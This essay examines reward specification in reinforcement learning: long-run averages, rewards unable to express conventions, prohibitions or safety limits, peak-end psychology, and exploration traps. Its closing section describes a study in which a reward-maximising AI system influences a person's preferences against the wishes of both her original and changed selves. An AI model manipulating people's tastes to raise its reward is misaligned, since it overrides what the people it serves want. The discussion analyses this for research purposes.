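Suppose the coin-toss supply has a one in a million chance of changing state each day. The power is then certain to be on half the time in the long run, so U rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. But if the toss leaves the power off, the clinic still waits about 2,700 years on average for it to come on. When Santos and colleagues added a little noise to their examples so that every state could eventually be reached from every other, the difference between expected and actual frequencies vanished for long-run averages but remained with discounting.

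Someone worried about her own future would do better to apply u to a discounted total, or to the total over her expected lifetime. Early rewards then affect how much she values later ones, so the state has to include a running total, which makes the problem much larger.

### Agents that explore until they are destroyed

An agent that learns by trial and error can create gambles like the coin toss for itself. Suppose one of two unmarked switches turns the power on for good and the other turns it off for good. No learning method can guarantee the agent better than an even chance of finding the right switch, because it can't undo a wrong choice.

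Researchers often avoid this difficulty by assuming that the agent can reach every state from every other, so it can recover from any mistake. Marklund and Van Roy made a related assumption about the futures people imagine after a clip. Another approach is to require only that the agent eventually does as well as possible from whatever state it is in. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows that this second approach can be disastrous.

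They consider an agent with rewards between 0 and 1 and an environment that may depend on the whole history h. The value of a policy is its expected discounted reward from now on, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment with computable probabilities,

$$V^*(h_{<t})-V^\pi(h_{<t})\to 0\quad\text{with probability one}$$

Here h<sub><t</sub> is the history before step t, V<sup>π</sup> is the value of the agent's policy, and V\* is the best possible value from the same history. If the agent has fallen into a trap where every action gives a reward of 0, both values are 0 and so is the gap between them, which is why Cohen and colleagues write that "an agent in a trap is (finally) acting optimally".

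Their theorem assumes that no course of action in the real environment gives a value approaching 1, the "No Heaven" assumption. Under this assumption, with probability one, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent that can act freely in the real world can normally find a way to destroy itself.

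The proof relies on showing that the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose the agent tries a computable plan of finite length nine times in a recognisable situation that keeps recurring, and then never tries it there again. Another computable environment looks the same up to that point but gives the maximum reward forever after the tenth try. The agent must be asymptotically optimal there too, but it would keep missing that reward because it never makes the tenth try. It must therefore try every such plan infinitely often in every such situation.

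If one such plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it, the agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving 100 tries and at most a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. As long as the plan remains available, the chance of surviving forever is zero.

Cohen and colleagues also prove a slightly weaker result for agents whose gap closes only on average over time. They contrast these agents with AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent that may stop exploring when the expected benefit is too small. In a simplified example, one action always gives a reward of 1/2, while the other gives 0 until an unknown date and 1 after it. The agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to the date never coming, and its discount factor is 0.9. Trying the uncertain action once at the start has a value of about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at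 step 100 and gets nothing, another attempt has a value of at most 0.46. The agent may therefore miss the better action for ever, which seems acceptable if exploring can be fatal.

The theorem has limits as a warning about real systems. It assumes an agent that must perform well in every computable environment, including absurd ones that reward the tenth attempt at self-destruction, so it doesn't apply if a designer rules those out. It also gives no timescale, so an agent could survive for a billion years without contradicting it.

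The long-run average, measured from the starting state, counts permanent destruction as a loss. So does sublinear regret, a standard learning guarantee that the agent's average shortfall per step from the best policy available at the start goes to zero. But no agent can guarantee sublinear regret when there may be unknown traps. Where mistakes are reversible, the guarantee still allows any finite amount of harm during learning, such as ten years of bad treatment by a medical agent that later finds the best policy.

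Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by handing control to a mentor. It does so more often when it expects to learn more about the environment or the mentor's policy. They prove that, in the limit, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers to it, provided Mentee doesn't give too much weight to the very distant future. In a simulation with a trap and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. But this theorem is also about the limit, and before then Mentee's safety depends on the mentor avoiding dangerous actions while exploring and on Mentee judging the risks correctly when it acts on its own beliefs.

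## Matching choices and absolute prohibitions: rankings no state reward reproduces

The clinic's choice between power supplies depended on how one day relates to the next. People can also care how an agent's choices in different situations relate to each other, even when there is no gamble and no single choice matters much.

### Two rooms, one convention

Suppose a hospital robot delivers supplies to two rooms. From a start state, a random transition takes it to room A or room B with equal probability. It puts the supplies on the left or the right of the door, reaches a state that records the room and the side, and returns to the start. The nurses need to find things in a hurry, so they want the supplies on the same side in both rooms, but they don't mind which side.

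A delivery takes three steps, so the robot spends a third of its time at the start and a sixth in each room. The remaining third goes to the four delivery states:

| Policy | A, left | A, right | B, left | B, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left in both rooms | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Right in both rooms | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Left in A, right in B | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Right in A, left in B | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |

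The two matching rows add up to 1/6 in every column, and so do the two mismatched rows. Average reward is linear in these frequencies, so for any reward on the states,

$$\bar r_{LL}+\bar r_{RR}=\bar r_{LR}+\bar r_{RL}$$

where the subscripts give the side used in A and then in B. If both matching policies had higher averages than both mismatched ones, the left-hand side would be larger. No state reward can therefore rank the policies as the nurses do. Rewarding actions wouldn't help either, because the delivery states already record what the robot did.

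A reward can still make one of the conventions best. If each left-hand delivery earns 1, using the left in both rooms averages 1/3, the mismatched policies average 1/6, and using the right in both averages 0. This reward is a reasonable way to instruct the robot, since the nurses would be happy with the result, but it is a badly wrong description of what they want because it ranks one of their two favourite policies last.

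Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, find that for any deterministic policy, there is a reward that makes it optimal. They still judge a reward by how it ranks all policies, because training often fails to find the best one and the reward is then used to compare imperfect ones. For example, if the robot has learned to use the right side in both rooms, it can raise its reward by switching sides in one room, which the nurses don't want.

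### Remembering the last side

We can fix this by adding the side of the robot's previous delivery to the state. A delivery now earns 1 if it is on the same side as the previous one. A robot that always uses the same side earns this on every delivery and averages 1/3 per step. A robot that uses one side in A and the other in B earns it only when it is sent to the same room twice in a row, which happens half the time, so it averages 1/6. Both matching policies now rank above both mismatched ones.

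This reward still doesn't quite capture what the nurses want, because it compares successive deliveries rather than deliveries to the two rooms. Suppose one robot always uses the left in A and uses it 80% of the time in B, while another uses the left 90% of the time in both. A delivery to A and a delivery to B match with probability 0.80 for the first robot and 0.82 for the second. Both robots earn the same average reward, because each uses the left 90% of the time overall. To distinguish them, the state has to record the last side used in each room, and the robot has to be rewarded for matching the last side used in the other room. The state then has to distinguish four possible records instead of two, and with ten rooms it would have to distinguish 1,024.

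### Which tasks can a reward express?

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, study this problem in general. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind for a learning agent, Bob, and has to convey it through a reward. The reward may depend on the latest state, action and next state, but not on earlier history. Alice can describe her task in three ways:

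- as a set of acceptable policies
- as a partial ordering of policies, which can leave some pairs unranked
- as a partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, such as "reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least the subgoal in under twenty"

They prove that each kind of task includes cases no reward can express. Their main counterexample has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that use each action in exactly one state. This is the nurses' problem with the labels swapped in one room. Another example is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

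Rewards also fail to capture preferences about what the agent would do in a state it never reaches. Alice accepts one policy and rejects another that differs only in what it would do in such a state. Both policies produce the same behaviour, so any reward gives them the same score.

Whether a reward can reproduce the ranking also depends on whether acceptable policies have to be equally good. If the nurses accepted anything except using the right in both rooms, a reward of 1 for each left-hand delivery would rank the three acceptable policies above the fourth. But if those three had to tie, the fourth would tie with them too, by the equation above.

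Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. It first computes how often each policy visits each state and action, with later visits discounted. A policy's score is the sum of these visits multiplied by the unknown rewards, so "policy 1 is better than policy 2" becomes a linear inequality. It then uses a linear program to find the rewards that maximize the smallest required gap between policies' scores. If this maximum is zero, no reward works.

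For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm checks only the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. Any other unacceptable policy can be improved one state at a time until it is optimal, and at least one policy along the way is in the fringe, so the original can't be better than every fringe policy. In the nurses' case, the two mismatched policies make up the fringe, and the inequalities contradict each other.

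Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. Some sets were inexpressible in nearly every setting, and inexpressible sets became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. Because the sets were random and not a sample of what people want, we can learn little from this about how often real preferences are inexpressible.

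### From discounted totals to averages

These results are about discounted totals, but most of them also hold for long-run averages. The robot's choice of side doesn't affect where it goes next, so discounted visits add up in the same way as long-run frequencies, and the nurses' problem is the same under both. The algorithm also works for averages if we replace discounted visits with expected state frequencies. Its shortcut relies on one-state improvements that never lower the average, and policy iteration provides these at least when every policy has a single recurrent class.

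The problem with unreachable states gets worse, because the average also ignores what a policy does in states it visits only finitely often.

The long-run average can also express some rankings that discounted rewards can't, even when a finite memory determines which reward applies. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) proves this in a comparison of 17 ways of stating an objective.

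A robot waits outside a room and enters with probability p at each step. Once inside, it stays and earns 1 per step. Its long-run average is 1 for every positive p and 0 if p is zero, which matches the preferences of someone who cares only that the robot gets inside eventually. A discounted total changes smoothly with p, so if it is the same for all positive values of p, it must be the same at zero too.

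### Prohibited actions

Suppose the robot can enter a patient's room with or without knocking, and it reaches the bedside on the next step either way. The two policies have the same state frequencies, so a person who forbids entering without knocking can't express that rule through a reward on the states.

As in the repair example, the state can record whether the robot knocked, and a reward of −K can penalise it for entering without knocking. But this lowers the long-run average only if the robot regularly enters without knocking. Doing so once subtracts K from the total reward once, which doesn't change the average however large K is.

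To make a single violation count, the state can carry a permanent mark that lowers the reward at every later step. If the robot has even a 0.1% chance of breaking the rule on each visit, it is certain to get the mark eventually, and its average is as low as if it had broken the rule on the first day. But once the robot has the mark, it has no further reason to knock unless each later violation carries its own penalty.

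Some rules can be broken only at one moment, for instance when the robot chooses once whether to copy a patient's private records. The penalty for the mark is then multiplied by the probability that the robot breaks the rule, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. Someone who regards an act as forbidden whatever its outcome would not accept that trade. An objective over outcomes also fails to represent this person's preferences.

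### Absolute priorities and limits

Suppose the robot chooses at each step whether to rest, work safely or work unsafely. Its supervisor prefers whichever policy spends less time on unsafe work, and she considers the amount of safe work only to break ties.

Suppose the reward is 0 for resting, 1 for safe work and −K for unsafe work. If the robot can't randomise, its policies produce only a few different time shares, and K = 10 ranks them correctly. If it can randomise, no value of K is large enough. With K = 999, a robot that works unsafely on a share δ of steps and safely on the rest averages 1 − 1000δ. For any δ below 0.001, this is more than the 0 earned by a robot that always rests, but the supervisor prefers the robot that rests. A larger K lowers this threshold but never to zero.

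No other numerical score can represent the supervisor's ranking either. For any share c between 0 and 1, two robots could both work unsafely on that share of steps, with the first resting on the other steps and the second working safely on them. The supervisor prefers the second, so any score that matched her ranking would be higher for it, leaving a gap between the two scores. Gaps for different values of c couldn't overlap, because she always prefers less unsafe work, so each gap would contain a fraction that no other gap contains. But there are uncountably many values of c and only countably many fractions, so no such score exists.

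The best policy here is still to work safely all the time, and the simple reward ranks it first. More generally, in a finite MDP a large enough penalty always makes the agent's best policies respect the priority, because there are only finitely many corners to compare. The size needed depends on the environment. A designer can therefore use a penalty in the agent's objective even though no reward reproduces the supervisor's full ranking.

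A limit on unsafe work is harder to express. Suppose safe work produces 1 unit per step and unsafe work produces 2, and the supervisor wants as much output as possible with unsafe work on at most 10% of steps. If the robot always works, the best policy does exactly 10% unsafe work and produces 1.1 units per step. The average of any state reward is linear in the unsafe share, so it is highest at a share of 0 or 1 unless all shares tie. No state reward can therefore make the supervisor's favorite policy the unique optimum, let alone reproduce her full ranking.

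Skalse and Abate prove a general result that covers both supervisors. If a person ranks policies by some combination of the totals from several rewards, a single reward can reproduce the ranking only if the combination ranks policies as a weighted sum would. This is because each total is linear in how often the policy visits each state and action, so a total that is determined by the others must be a linear function of them. Skalse and Abate compare this with Harsanyi's theorem in social choice, in which a group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The same reasoning works for long-run averages, because the long-run frequencies that policies can achieve form a convex set.

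The result also means that no state reward can reproduce a ranking of policies by their worst reward. If a robot divides its time between two wards and the supervisor wants the worse-served ward to do as well as possible, she prefers an equal split. A weighted sum either favours giving all the time to one ward or makes every split equally good.

One alternative is to use several rewards and require a minimum on each. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that this can pick out any set of deterministic policies. For the nurses, two rewards are enough. The first gives +1 for a left-hand delivery in A and −1 for one in B, and the second reverses the signs. Requiring both averages to be at least zero admits the two matching policies and excludes the two mismatched ones. But it also admits a robot that tosses a coin at every door, because that robot uses its left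 hand equally often in both rooms.

### Utilities of totals, and what could have happened

Skalse and Abate also consider a risk-averse person who wants to maximise the expected value of a curved function of the total reward, such as its logarithm. They prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, if two rewards rank every conceivable trajectory in the same way, their totals differ only by a shift and a change of scale. No new reward can therefore have totals equal to that curved function of the original totals.

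The corresponding result for averages is easier to prove. Two rewards that rank every mixture of states the same way can differ only in shift and scale, so the realised average under one can't, for example, be the square root of the realised average under the other. In a particular environment, many trajectories may be impossible, so a suitable reward may still exist, as it did when the clinic's permanent half-strength supply had its own state.

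A third group of tasks concerns what an agent could do as well as what it does. Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks, and their example is the instruction that an agent should always be *able* to return to its start state. Suppose a storeroom door opens from the inside in one hospital but locks behind the robot in another. Under this instruction, the robot may enter the storeroom in the first hospital but not in the second.

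In any single environment, an ordinary reward can express a modal task, because a designer who knows the environment can list the states to avoid. Skalse and Abate prove that no single ordinary reward does this in every environment, unless the task doesn't really depend on the environment. Abel and colleagues similarly show that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them.

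A long-run average ranks policies only within a single MDP, so modal tasks are not a direct counterexample to it. They do make it harder to interpret r as what the person values for its own sake. The person doesn't object to the storeroom itself, only to what may follow from entering it. Penalizing entry therefore treats a means as an end, much like the conflated rewards in the three-state example. A robot that learned this penalty in the second hospital would avoid a safe storeroom in the first.

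### The five axioms

Bowling and colleagues add an axiom about time, which they call temporal indifference, to the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Without discounting, a person who satisfies it doesn't care whether an event t is added to the start of history h or history h′, if the two histories are equally likely.

This is enough to turn a utility into a sum of rewards. Let h′ be the empty history, give it a utility of 0, and write r(t) for the utility of t alone. The axiom then gives

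$$\tfrac12\,u(t,h)+\tfrac12\cdot 0=\tfrac12\,r(t)+\tfrac12\,u(h)$$

so u(t, h) = r(t) + u(h). Applying this to each event in turn makes the utility of a history the sum of its rewards. With discounting, the rule becomes u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where the discount factor γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and may depend on the event. Bowling and colleagues' theorem is that a preference satisfies all five axioms exactly when such an r and γ exist.

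The nurses' preferences violate the axiom about time, whatever the discount factor. Putting an earlier event in front multiplies the difference in utility between a left-hand and a right-hand delivery in B by γ(t), which can't change its sign. But the nurses want the delivery in B to match the one in A, so the sign has to depend on the delivery in A. Bowling and colleagues make this argument about Abel and colleagues' main counterexample. The counterexample with the unreachable state satisfies all the axioms but breaks an assumption that two policies are equally good if they produce the same histories.

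| Axiom | What it requires | Someone who violates it | Can a richer state help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | She can compare any two options | She can't rank fairer care against faster care | No |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | She would pay to swap C for B, B for A, and A for C, and end up where she started | No |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option doesn't change their ranking | She accepts risk up to a fixed limit | No |
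| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and the worst of three options is exactly as good as the middle one | She gives safety absolute priority | No |
| Temporal indifference | An earlier event can scale the difference between two later ones but can't reverse it | She wants today's choice to match yesterday's | Often |

The supervisor with the 10% limit violates independence. She prefers safe work to unsafe work when she has to choose one for certain. But if there is a 90% chance of safe work whatever she chooses, she prefers unsafe work for the other 10%, because it produces more and keeps her within the limit. She also violates continuity. Her favourite option has exactly 10% unsafe work, and adding any further chance of unsafe work makes it unacceptable, so no gamble between that option and unsafe work is exactly as good as safe work.

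Like the owner who put a limit on variance, she will go back on her plans. If the robot has a one in ten chance of reaching a place where it can work unsafely, then before it sets out she approves of it working unsafely there, but once it arrives she objects. In an appendix, Bowling and colleagues suggest a further axiom, sequential consistency, that rules this out. It requires that what is best after some history doesn't depend on other histories that could have happened but didn't.

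The supervisor who gives safety absolute priority is not inconsistent in this way. She satisfies independence and violates only continuity, and many people would find her preferences reasonable. Bowling and colleagues note that Hausner dropped continuity in 1953 to extend the theory to utilities with several dimensions.

### Options that cannot be compared

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) question completeness. They point out that anyone who writes down a reward function is committed to all five axioms, and so to comparing every pair of experiences. Drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang, they give two examples of pairs that may not be comparable: happiness and justice, and a walk on the beach and eating breakfast. Chang holds that one thing can be greater than another only in some particular respect, such as mass or length.

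Such pairs are not ties, because being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them. Suppose a hospital manager can't choose between a policy that gives faster care and one that gives fairer care. If she were indifferent, making the faster policy one minute faster would make her prefer it. If she still can't choose after that change, no pair of numbers represents her position, since adding any amount to one of two equal averages breaks the tie.

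This causes little difficulty when the reward is an agent's objective, since the agent has to do something. Abel and colleagues (2021) count a partial ordering as expressed if the reward agrees with every comparison Alice has made, however it ranks the remaining pairs. But when the reward is meant to describe what the manager wants, those extra rankings are judgments she never made. We could instead represent her preferences with several rewards, and say that she prefers one policy to another only if it has a higher average on all of them. Some policies would then be worse than others, but not every pair would be ranked.

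### How much a richer state can repair

The usual reply to examples like the nurses' is that the state left something out. Bowling and colleagues report that Abel and others found a simple way to construct states that resolves the matching counterexample. The states can also include a finite machine that tracks what has happened and determines the current reward.

I find this convincing for the nurses because the memory is small and records something they would mention if asked what they wanted. Abel and colleagues give reasons for caution about the general strategy. They take the environment's states as given, and they note that rewards on whole histories are hard to learn because the number of histories grows so quickly. The delivery robot has four possible deliveries each time, so there are more than a million possible histories after ten deliveries.

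A richer state also makes it harder to learn a reward from clips. A 25-step clip shows about eight of the robot's deliveries, which is enough for an annotator to see whether the robot is consistent. The clip won't usually show whether the robot broke a rule a year ago, so the annotator would need to see the permanent mark as well as the behaviour.

The more serious problem is that the assumption constrains preferences less as the state includes more information. To make it testable, we have to fix the states before looking at what people prefer. The meaning of r also changes, as it did for the clinic, because the nurses do not want "the same side as last time" for its own sake at a particular moment. This change affects the definition of conflation, which separates what a person wants in a state from what she expects to follow.

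Letting the reward depend on history does not help when preferences violate one of the other four axioms. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) describes a person who considers some event an unacceptable risk. She ranks options with no chance of the event by their expected utility. She ranks all other options below these, and compares them only by how likely the event is. She may prefer one safe option to another, but adding a 1% chance of the event to both makes her indifferent, which violates independence. Her preferences are complete and transitive, but no reward represents them, even one that depends on the whole history. Colaço Carr and colleagues show that she can still have a best policy, at least when the process has a fixed end.

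## How people judge experiences over time, and what happens when their tastes change

The nurses, supervisors and clinic are invented, but psychologists have asked real people to compare experiences that last for a while. One of their best-known results seems at first to support averaging.

### The cold-water experiment

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had 32 male students put a hand in cold water twice. In the short trial, a student kept one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed by about a degree. The extra 30 seconds were still unpleasant, but less so for most students. The order of the trials varied, and the students didn't know in advance how they would differ. During each trial they used a dial to rate their discomfort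 from 0 to 14. They expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat.

Twenty-two of the 32 chose the long trial. In a repeat of the experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 did. The long trial includes all the pain of the short one plus half a minute of milder pain, so someone minimising total pain would never choose it.

Someone minimising average pain might. The mean rating after 60 seconds was about 8.4 in both trials, and it fell by 2.65 over the last 30 seconds of the long one. If we assume that discomfort was 8.4 throughout the first minute and then fell steadily, we get these figures:

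| | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
| Total discomfort (rating × seconds) | 504 | 716 |
| Average discomfort | 8.4 | 8.0 |

The long trial's total is 42% higher, but its average is 5% lower.

The second comparison depends heavily on the assumption about the first minute. The long trial has the lower average only if discomfort in the first minute averaged more than about 7.1, the average for the last half-minute. If discomfort had instead climbed steadily from 4 to 8.4 during the first minute, it would have averaged 6.2 for that minute and 6.5 for the whole long trial. Choosing the long trial would then have conflicted with minimising the average too.

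Even on the favourable figures, the students' choice doesn't support ranking policies by long-run average. The table divides each trial's total by that trial's own length, whereas the long-run average divides every policy's total by the same number of steps. After the short trial, a student can spend 30 seconds with his hand in a dry towel. If we rate those seconds as 0, his average over 90 seconds is 5.6, against 8.0 for the long trial.

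If he does only one more trial in an endless life, the two options have the same long-run average. If he does one every day forever, the short trial is better. On our figures, the long trial has the better long-run average only if he starts each new trial within about 11 seconds of finishing the last. So people who ignore how long an experience lasts are in a sense averaging, but only over the experience and not over their whole life, as the model does.

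### Peaks, ends and whole lives

Kahneman and colleagues instead explain the choice by suggesting that people judge an unpleasant experience by roughly the average of its worst moment and its last moment. Psychologists call this the "peak-end rule", and they use "duration neglect" to mean people's disregard for how long the experience lasts. On our figures, the short trial scores 8.4 by this rule and the long one 7.1.

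The rule also fits the differences between students. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by two points or more at the end of the long trial, 17 chose to repeat it. The other 11 felt little or no relief, and six of them chose the short trial. For these 11, the peak and end were about the same in both trials, so the rule predicts no strong preference. But a student who judged each trial by its average discomfort would also be nearly indifferent if his discomfort was roughly constant.

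An earlier study by Varey and Kahneman separates the two explanations better. Participants saw a series of discomfort ratings, supposedly made by someone else at five-minute intervals, and judged the whole episode. They rated 2, 5, 8, 4 as much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, even though the longer series only adds five minutes of discomfort. The average falls only from 5 to 4.75, while the peak-end score falls from 8 to 6. The peak and end explained 94% of the variance in the judgments, and adding duration explained only another 3%.

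Redelmeier and Kahneman found a similar pattern in patients having a colonoscopy. The patients reported their discomfort every minute, then rated the whole procedure immediately afterwards and again a month later. Their discomfort at the worst and last moments predicted both ratings fairly well. The procedures took from 4 to 69 minutes, but their length had no significant effect on either rating. Doctors and nurses who rated the patients' discomfort without seeing the minute-by-minute reports also neglected duration.

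Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman later tested this in a randomised trial, published in 2003. For half the patients, doctors left the tip of the instrument in place for a short time at the end, which made the procedure longer but its last moments milder. These patients remembered it as less unpleasant.

The wider evidence is less decisive about which moments matter. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results and found a correlation of 0.58 between peak-end scores and people's overall judgments, which leaves about two thirds of the variance unexplained. It found almost no effect of duration. But the average of the whole experience predicted judgments about as well as the peak and end did. An experience with a bad peak and a bad end usually has a bad average too, so most data can't show whether people judge by the average or by the peak and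 end.

The result matters for learning rewards from clips, because an annotator who gives extra weight to a clip's last moment can look as if she is thinking about what comes next. Both habits favour clips that end in a good state.

Length also seems to count for little when people judge whole lives. In three studies, Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (*End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, 2001) found that people rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly above the same life with some mildly pleasant years added. The researchers called this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died young. People also rated a terrible life as better when it had some moderately bad years added.

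In both cases, the average over the years gives the right prediction and the total doesn't. For example, adding five years at 6 out of 10 to a life of 30 years at 9 raises the total from 270 to 300 but lowers the average from 9 to 8.6. However, the average doesn't explain why the effect was weaker when Diener and colleagues put the moderate years in the middle of a life instead of at the end. The average changes by the same amount wherever those years fall.

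The raters were judging other people's lives from short descriptions, and they may have been judging the story as much as the experience. *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives* argues that events after a person's death affect ratings of her life much as its ending does. An average over her own experiences can't change after she dies, so anyone whose rating changes because of later events must be judging something other than that average. An average reward could still include such events if r assigned numbers to states of the world that she never experienced.

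### Saving the best for last

People also care about order when they plan ahead. In an example George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec described in 1993, most people who liked the idea of a free dinner at a fancy French restaurant would rather have it in one month than in two. But when the offer was a French dinner and a more ordinary Greek one, a majority of them put the French dinner second because they wanted the series to improve.

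The long-run average can't represent either preference, because it stays the same when the two dinners swap order or when a single dinner moves to a later date.

An endless process in a finite MDP can't keep improving forever, because its expected rewards eventually settle into a repeating pattern. But people could still care about the order of rewards within that pattern. Suppose one job has daily rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 over each week, and another has the same rewards in reverse order. Both jobs have the same long-run average reward of 4 per day, even if people prefer the one that improves through the week.

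We can't favour the improving week by recording yesterday's level in the state and adding a reward for each rise and an equal penalty for each fall of the same size. The rises and falls cancel over a full week, just as the bonuses in reward shaping do. Making falls count double doesn't help either, because rises and falls each total 6 in both the improving week and its reverse.

A reward of 1 for every day better than the one before, regardless of how much better, would distinguish the two jobs. The improving week includes six such days, and the other week only one. A richer state can therefore represent a taste for steady improvement if we choose the bonus carefully. Even with a richer state, though, a single period of improvement before a permanent plateau doesn't affect the long-run average.

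### How impatient are people?

The long-run average also requires indifference to any finite delay. In a survey Richard Thaler published in 1981, people said how much money they would want later instead of $15 now. The median answers were $20 after a month, $50 after a year and $100 after ten years. With continuous compounding, these amounts imply annual discount rates of about 345%, 120% and 19%.

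People's discount rates fall as the delay grows, which can make them change their minds. Someone might prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later take the $100 rather than wait another day for the $110. An exponential discounter would make the same choice both times, and so would a person who ignored delay altogether.

Choices about money are an imperfect measure of impatience. People may prefer an earlier payment because they doubt the later one will arrive, because they expect to be richer by then and need it less, or because they could bank the money now and earn interest. None of these reasons implies that they care less about future enjoyment for its own sake. But such choices don't support the axiom of time invariance in Marinacci's defence of averaging, which requires a person to be indifferent to losing any finite initial stretch of a stream.

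Whether this matters depends on the decision. A discount rate of 19% a year is a factor of about 0.9995 per day, so someone with that rate would nearly always agree with an averager about how to run a machine that breaks and is repaired every few weeks. The two would disagree about a large sacrifice now for a permanent benefit that starts in 30 years, because the discounter gives the first day of that benefit only about 0.3% as much weight as today.

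### Mistakes and considered preferences

A defender of the average can reply that these experiments test short episodes, often judged from memory, whereas the model describes what people want on reflection. Kahneman and colleagues agree that the students who chose the long trial made a mistake. They don't believe these students would keep a hand in the water after 60 seconds if offered a dry towel. On average, the students also wrongly remembered the long trial as less cold at its coldest, and six of the 32 thought it had been shorter.

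Kahneman and colleagues are less sure what doctors should do. Few patients would agree in advance to extra pain just to improve a memory. But patients who had experienced both versions of a procedure would generally ask to repeat the longer one, and we usually trust choices more when they are based on experience. Kahneman and colleagues leave open which preference should have authority.

The reply is weaker for the dinners, because the people who planned them chose between clearly described options and had nothing to misremember. Someone who saves the better meal for later because she enjoys looking forward to it isn't obviously confused.

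Correcting people's mistakes needn't lead to averaging either. In 1997 Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin defended adding up the value of every moment. One of their conditions is that extending an experience with neutral moments doesn't change its value. Averaging violates this condition, because adding a minute at 0 to a minute at 8.4 halves the average discomfort. Experiences of equal length rank the same by total or by average. But for policies that run forever, someone who adds up moments has reason to use a finer criterion than the average, such as overtaking, under which one painful procedure still affects the ranking.

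Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker (2014), in *Average Utility Maximization*, work out what someone must accept to rank finite sequences of any length by their average. Three of their conditions, together with the one about neutral moments, separate the rules we have met:

| Condition | Total | Average | Peak-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order of moments doesn't matter (symmetry) | Yes | Yes | No |
| The ranking of two equally long sequences doesn't depend on a moment they share (joint independence) | Yes | Yes | No |
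| Repeating a whole sequence makes it neither better nor worse (replication equivalence) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adding neutral moments makes no difference | Yes | No | No |

The peak-end rule breaks joint independence because a moment added to two sequences can become the peak of both, so the difference between their original peaks no longer counts. For example, two sequences of discomfort might be (9, 4) and (6, 5). If both begin with an added moment at 10, they have the same peak, and the first is better because it ends at 4. If the added moment is at 0 instead, the second is better because its peak and end average 5.5, compared with 6.5 for the first.

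Kothiyal and colleagues prove that a person ranks sequences by their average utility exactly when her preferences meet the first three conditions in the table, are complete and transitive, and satisfy an Archimedean axiom. Under this axiom, enough repetitions of a small advantage can outweigh any disadvantage, so the supervisor who gave safety absolute priority would reject it.

Their proof also shows how to measure utility without gambles. Suppose someone ranks ten mild days above six good days with four bad ones, but below seven good days with three bad ones. The utility of a mild day must then lie between 60% and 70% of the way from that of a bad day to that of a good one. Longer sequences narrow the range.

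Replication equivalence is the hardest condition to accept for experiences, because it implies that ten hours of toothache are as bad as one. Kothiyal and colleagues point out that their theorem also covers gambles, if we read a sequence of five outcomes as a lottery that gives each with probability one fifth. A repeated or reordered sequence then describes the same lottery, so replication equivalence and symmetry hold automatically. These conditions restrict preferences only when the outcomes happen one after another.

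All endless policies last equally long, so the toothache example isn't a direct objection to the long-run average. *A simple and general axiomatization of average utility maximization for infinite streams* (Li and Wakker, 2024) gives separate axioms for the endless case. Indifference to order is still a strong requirement, and the dinners suggest that many people would reject it even after thinking about it.

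### When a policy changes what someone wants

So far the person's tastes have stayed the same while she lives with a policy, but a policy can change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this with an MDP in which the person has a cognitive state at each step. This state includes whatever affects her judgment of events, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and an action can change the cognitive state as well as the outside world.

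In one example with a single outside state, an AI system can either leave a person alone or influence her. Influencing her puts her in a changed cognitive state for the next step, and leaving her alone returns her to the original one. Her original self gives a reward of 5 for being left alone and 0 for being influenced. Her changed self gives 25 for being left alone and 20 for being influenced. Both selves therefore prefer being left alone by 5 per step.

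Carroll and colleagues call it real-time reward when the self who is present at each step provides the reward for that step. If the person starts as her original self, the long-run averages are as follows:

| Policy | Judged by the original self | Judged by the changed self | Real-time reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always leave her alone | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| Always influence her | 0 | 20 | 20 |

An agent that maximises average real-time reward always influences her, although neither of her selves wants it to. It does so because her changed self rates everything higher.

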